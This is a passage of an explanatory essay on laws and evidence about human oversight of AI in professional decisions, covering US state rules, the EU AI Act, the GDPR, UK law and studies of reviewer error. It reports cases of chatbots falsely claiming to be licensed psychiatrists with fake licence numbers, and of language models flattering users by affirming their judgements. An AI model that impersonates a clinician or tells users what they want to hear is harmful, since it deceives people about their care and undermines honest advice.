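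Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's Act almost word for word in June 2026. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, although the state already restricts the use of software to refuse medical care. A larger group of eleven states requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Those states' laws cover some general-purpose products that Illinois's Act probably does not.

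No penalty under the Illinois Act seems to have become public by November 2026. The most prominent case comes from Pennsylvania, which had no such law when it sued Character Technologies in May 2026. The company's site, Character.AI, lets users create and talk to invented characters. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) describes the complaint, in which an investigator who said he felt sad and empty talked to a character called Emilie. The character allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a false licence number and said that assessing him for medication was "within my remit as a Doctor". Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* notes that the state relied on its decades-old Medical Practice Act and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

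White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, found that chatbots on five other companies' sites also gave false medical licence numbers when asked, though on some sites the reporter had to create the doctor character first. If Pennsylvania wins, states will have less need for a special law against chatbots that pose as clinicians. Illinois also bans chatbots from offering therapy even when they disclose that they are software, and trials like Therabot's call that part of its law into question.

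### What psychologists' own guidance says

The American Psychological Association allows more than Illinois does in some respects. Under its 2025 ethical guidance for psychologists in practice, AI should add to professional judgement without replacing it. Psychologists should tell clients about AI and get their informed consent, protect client data, check outputs for errors and bias, and remain responsible for the final decision. The association's ethics code already held psychologists responsible for how they interpret psychological test results, even when an automated service has scored the test.

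In November 2025 the association also issued a health advisory warning the public not to rely on general chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. The association said that most of these products lack adequate evidence and regulation, and called for more research and for safeguards for children and other vulnerable users.

Neither document has the force of law, but a licensing board may use professional guidance to judge whether a psychologist acted competently. A psychologist who follows the guidance could still break the Illinois Act, for example by using a mood-detection tool on a client, even if she tells him about it, gets his consent and checks its results carefully. She could also comply with the Act and miss something she needs to know, such as what a chatbot has been telling the client between sessions, because the Act does not require her to ask whether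 he uses one.

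## European and British law on human oversight, and whether reviewers can do what it asks

The European Union's AI Act applies across professions and regulates software according to its purpose, whereas Illinois lists what software may do in a single profession. If a system's purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the company that supplies it (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer, usually the professional's employer) must choose suitable people to do so. European and British data protection law also gives people some protection against decisions in which no human took a real part.

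### Which professional uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act by two routes. The first covers products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive, so a use missing from it is not high-risk by the second route, however serious its consequences.

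Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits, healthcare or social services, and systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law. It also covers the use of AI to recruit and manage staff. The tool that sorted the Department of Veterans Affairs' contracts would fall outside the list, because it assessed companies' contracts rather than people's claims. Nothing on the list deals with company boards.

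It is unclear whether the high-risk rules cover child protection scores. The entry on public services covers things people apply for or receive, such as childcare and housing support, but families do not apply for child protection investigations. Another entry covers predictions of who will become a victim of crime, but only when the police, similar authorities or someone acting on their behalf uses them. A European agency might therefore be able to use a score like Colorado's without meeting the high-risk rules, unless regulators read "social services" broadly.

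These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products. According to the European Commission, systems already in use need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A council that bought a system in late 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before the oversight rules applied.

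### What a reviewer must be able to do

Suppose an official in a city housing office reviews a system's assessments of who qualifies for social housing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system's design must enable her to do. She must be able to interpret its output correctly and understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong. She must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any given case, and to stop the system. The design must also help her "remain aware" of automation bias.

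Article 14 makes these things possible but does not require anyone to do them. A system complies even if the official who could reverse its assessments never reads them. The Act requires the review itself only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

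Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the official's employer to give oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, the employer must also tell the affected staff and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not mention time for review. A court might decide that support includes enough time to read the file, but an employer with a backlog will be tempted to assume that it doesn't.

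*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues of what a good reviewer needs. She must have enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the power to act on it, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion can weaken, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 cover knowledge and power in some detail but have little on fatigue or motivation. A target like the one naviHealth's former staff described can destroy motivation in even a well-trained reviewer.

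The duty on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Even a provider that displays a warning on every screen cannot see how many cases the housing office gives each official. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm in a few seconds that a stop button exists, but has to watch people work to find out whether they would press it.

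### Process and judgement in Article 6(3)

Some systems used for purposes on the list do only clerical work, and Article 6(3) exempts them. In effect, it is a legal test of the difference between process and judgement. A provider can claim the exemption if its system does any one of the following:

1. performs a narrow procedural task;
2. improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
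3. detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. does preparatory work for an assessment.

The conditions share the idea that the system should not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission wants regulators to read them narrowly, and says that a provider cannot qualify just by adding a requirement for human involvement. But the provider assesses its own system. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, according to the law firm William Fry.

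Software that sorts school applications by the year group on the form performs a procedural task. Scoring the applications is not a procedural task, and neither is labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", because the label is a value judgement. A system that decides which elderly people should get scarce hours of home care first is high-risk. So is one that only flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even though an official then investigates, because the flag can delay or suspend the payment.

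A system that drafts a decision is also high-risk, even if it handles only small claims. A European version of the AI Arbitrator would probably be high-risk, since the list extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. However, software may polish the style of a judgment that a judge has already written. It may also compare her draft with the file and point out factual questions she has not addressed, as long as it does not suggest the answers. The distinction depends on whether she made up her mind before she saw the software's output. Social workers would get the same protection if they wrote down their own impressions before opening an AI summary.

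The Commission finds summaries harder to classify. It would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, if she reviews the relevant information in the reports herself. It would also exempt a tool that summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary. But it suggests that a tool that summarises the key arguments from a court transcript might not be exempt.

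The exemption for conversations is too generous. A summary that omits a mother's remark about shutting her son's bedroom door treats that remark as less useful than the ones it keeps. A filing system that labelled a document as less useful would lose its exemption, even though the official could still read the document. A note-taking tool that also proposes actions would have a weaker claim to the exemption, because in an example about visa files the Commission exempts the software only if it does not suggest next steps.

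The exemption also depends on officials checking the tool's summaries. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, so once a provider has exempted its tool on this basis, they don't oblige the employer to train the officials or give them authority to reject a summary. A family's only protection may be a social worker who skims each summary for two minutes. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking providers for evidence that users of such tools check the summaries.

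Providers cannot avoid the test by splitting a system into harmless parts. The Commission gives the example of a court system that extracts facts from claims, searches for similar cases and suggests text for the decision. The part that extracts facts might be exempt on its own, but the combined system is high-risk.

The exemption does not cover profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. A system that does this for a purpose on the list is always high-risk, however small its task. Predicting which applicants will become dependent on benefits is profiling, though sorting them by age may not be. If a summary tool whose purpose was on the list began to estimate how well a parent was coping, it would also lose the exemption.

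All of this could change, because the European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right is not limited to listed kinds of decision, but it does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

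The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee confirm each result. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it answered only in general terms and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

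The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have said that it did not decide and the bank could not have explained the calculation. The court considered what determined the outcome in practice rather than the parties' formal roles, which is the right test for much of the decision support in this field. A regulator could apply the same test to an insurer whose doctors almost always refused care once a predicted discharge date had passed.

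The court did not set a level of agreement at which reliance becomes strong, and agreement is a poor measure of reliance. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the bail formula almost as often without seeing its score as after seeing it. Better evidence would come from withholding the score in some cases, as the researchers did there, or from the reasons people give when they depart from it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR by rewriting the right as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament was still working on the changes to data protection law. The AI Act amendment that took effect in July did not change Article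 22.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has already rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act still mostly forbids fully automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. As most social care files contain health information, the old restriction still largely applies there.

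These safeguards apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define the phrase, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, described such involvement in guidance on AI written before the Act. Reviewers must play an active part, not a token one. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it against all the available information, including factors the system did not consider. An official who reads the applicant's letter and can overrule the score would meet this description, but one who confirms two refusals a minute would not, whatever her job title.

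The British test is better than a requirement for a signature because it depends on what the reviewer did, but a reviewer can pass it without making the decisions more accurate. She can be active, competent and independent, and still be wrong more often than the system she overrules.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer critics of a poor tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and keep using it. If the tool then causes harm, the blame is likely to fall on the reviewer,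 as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which oversight counts as a safeguard until someone shows that it failed.

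One reply to Green is that people can oversee algorithms well. In the Colorado child protection trial, for example, teams free to depart from the algorithm's score seem to have made better decisions than teams without the score. But Green could reasonably cite the trial in support of his own view, because the agency tested its arrangement before relying on it, which most agencies do not do.

A second reply is that oversight does not excuse a bad system under the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must separately meet standards for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with the risks that remain. This reply works well for high-risk systems but poorly for exempt summaries, which face fewer rules partly because an official is expected to check the output.

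Others defend oversight because it gives the person affected someone who must answer for the decision. This is true and important, but it does not address Green's objection unless the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result.

Himmelreich (2026), a philosopher at Syracuse University, goes further than Green in *Humans Out of the Loop*. He argues that people often mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the system's advice just when it would help them most. He suggests that decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI. This could be sensible where someone has shown that the advice is better than the reviewer's own view. But in Allegheny County, such a rule would have made screeners follow scores that the software had miscalculated.

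### What experiments show about reviewers

The broadest evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. More work will fall into this second group as systems improve.

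Training seems to offer limited protection against automation bias. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI, who diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73 per cent. These doctors knew more about AI than most of the people whom Article 14 expects to "remain aware" of automation bias.

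Experienced reviewers catch more wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists were correct about 82 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they were correct about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the least experienced.

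One purpose of Article 14 is to prevent discrimination, and researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have tested whether reviewers do this. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) gave hiring or lending decisions to 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one case at a time has no other cases to compare it with, a problem that also applies to bias in social work summaries.

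In most of these experiments, the reviewer had little or no information that the system lacked. The experiments therefore tested whether people can improve on a machine by thinking harder about the same facts, which they usually can't. The screening team in Colorado, by contrast, had the caller's account, which was not part of the score. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict between laboratory and field results, so it is worth asking what any reviewer knows that the system does not.

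Workplace studies show how tedious oversight can be, which short experiments miss. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues in 2025, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak.

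*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A new filter for choosing which conversations to read and a feature for sharing examples with each other both helped, but the tutors still doubted their influence. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer had used their comments to update the assistant only once. The study was small and did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show that bored reviewers miss more errors, although they probably do.

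### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose an agency's AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case and corrects 20 of the errors. She also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which is 28.5 cases on average. The number of errors after her review is:

50 − 20 + 28.5 = 58.5

Total errors have risen from 50 to about 58, although she accepted 97 per cent of the correct outputs and caught two in five of the system's mistakes. Correct outputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so her few false alarms added more errors than her corrections removed.

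In general, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

In this example, she would have to correct at least 29 of the 50 errors, or wrongly change no more than about 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs. The table shows the effect of some possible changes.

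| Change | Errors before review | Corrected | Wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| She corrects 30 errors | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| She wrongly changes only 1% of correct outputs | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| She sees only the 200 most doubtful cases, which contain 35 errors | 50 | 14 | 5 | 41 |
| The system makes only 20 errors | 20 | 8 | 29.4 | 41.4 |

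In the fourth row, the reviewer's success rates stay the same, but she gets fewer cases, chosen because the system is more likely to be wrong about them. This requires a system that can identify doubtful cases, and it leaves 15 errors in cases she never sees. The last row is awkward for defenders of review, because when the system improves and the reviewer does not, her work more than doubles the number of errors.

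Counting errors equally may also be a mistake. If the system's errors are mostly wrongful refusals and hers are mostly payments to people who did not quite qualify, her review could be worthwhile. She makes 20 corrections and 28.5 wrong changes, so her review does more good than harm if each of the system's errors is at least 1.43 times as bad as one of hers. An agency could make a net benefit more likely by letting one reviewer reverse a refusal but requiring a second person to agree before anyone reverses an approval.

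This reviewer would probably pass the British test, since she departed from the system 48 or 49 times and so was not rubber-stamping its output. Her employer might even cite those departures as proof that its oversight works. The problem would become clear only if someone checked which departures were right.

### Colleagues, developers and the people affected

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the calculation is wrong to treat the reviewer as someone alone at a screen, with fixed abilities. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises from people's dealings with one another. If so, a professional's ability to oversee AI also depends on her relationships, including those with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect.

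Banks worries that AI will weaken relationships between colleagues. A confident score or a fluent draft makes it seem unnecessary to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Professionals who get used to such agreement may find it harder to take criticism from colleagues, which is often how they would learn that they were wrong.

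Developers can correct faults that a reviewer cannot. A housing official who notices that the system keeps misreading one kind of tenancy can overrule it case by case, but telling the developer could fix the problem for everyone. Banks wants professionals to help choose and repair the data and to monitor the models with the people who build them. Without that link, professionals may wonder, as the tutors did, whether their corrections change anything.

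In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by dividing oversight into layers. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, others study the system's behaviour over weeks, and compliance staff enforce the rules. The recruiters in the Commission's experiment could not have detected discrimination by checking single outputs, but an analyst with a few thousand decisions could have found it in an afternoon.

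People affected by a decision often know things that nobody else does. A mother, for example, can correct a summary of her own words more reliably than an auditor can, if someone shows it to her. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises debates about human control for focusing on the professional who uses the system and neglecting the person subject to the decision.

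Banks's account is an essay with no measurements of her own. The child protection studies gave only weak evidence that discussion among colleagues helps, and groups can also agree on a mistake. Her account is best read as a list of things to check, besides the reviewer's attention, when oversight fails.

### Checks on the reviewers

An employer can measure how well a reviewer catches errors by planting wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real ones and removing them before they affect anyone. This works best for mistakes of fact, such as a wrong date or an allegation missing from a summary, because nobody can plant a known error in a question on which competent people disagree. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50 seeded errors, her true detection rate would probably be between about 28 and 54 per cent.

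The employer must also include outputs known to be correct, or it will reward people for changing everything. This takes far more cases. If the reviewer wrongly changed 15 of 500 correct outputs, her true rate could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent, which is too wide a range to show whether she was above the 2.1 per cent limit in the example. A single office may therefore have to pool results from several reviewers or several months.

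A record of overrides should include the reviewer's reason and any information she used that the system did not have. Each month, an experienced colleague could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. The sample should include cases where the reviewer accepted the system's output, because those include the errors she missed. Managers should not set a target for agreement or overrides, because either target would change the behaviour they are trying to measure.

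Reviewers also need time that stays protected when the queue grows. Reading 1,000 cases for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which is more than a full-time employee works in a month. An employer without enough staff time for this should carefully choose fewer cases for review instead of cutting each review to two minutes. Senior managers are responsible for that choice, much as directors must supervise the work they delegate.

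Finally, the person affected needs a way to contest the decision with someone who did not make it, and enough information to do so. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle many people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms them. It covers only high-risk systems, so a mother whose assessment relied on an exempt summary will not have this right. She can use data protection law to see her file and ask for corrections, but she first has to know that software wrote part of it. The council could tell her, and give her the summary to read while the social worker still remembers the visit.
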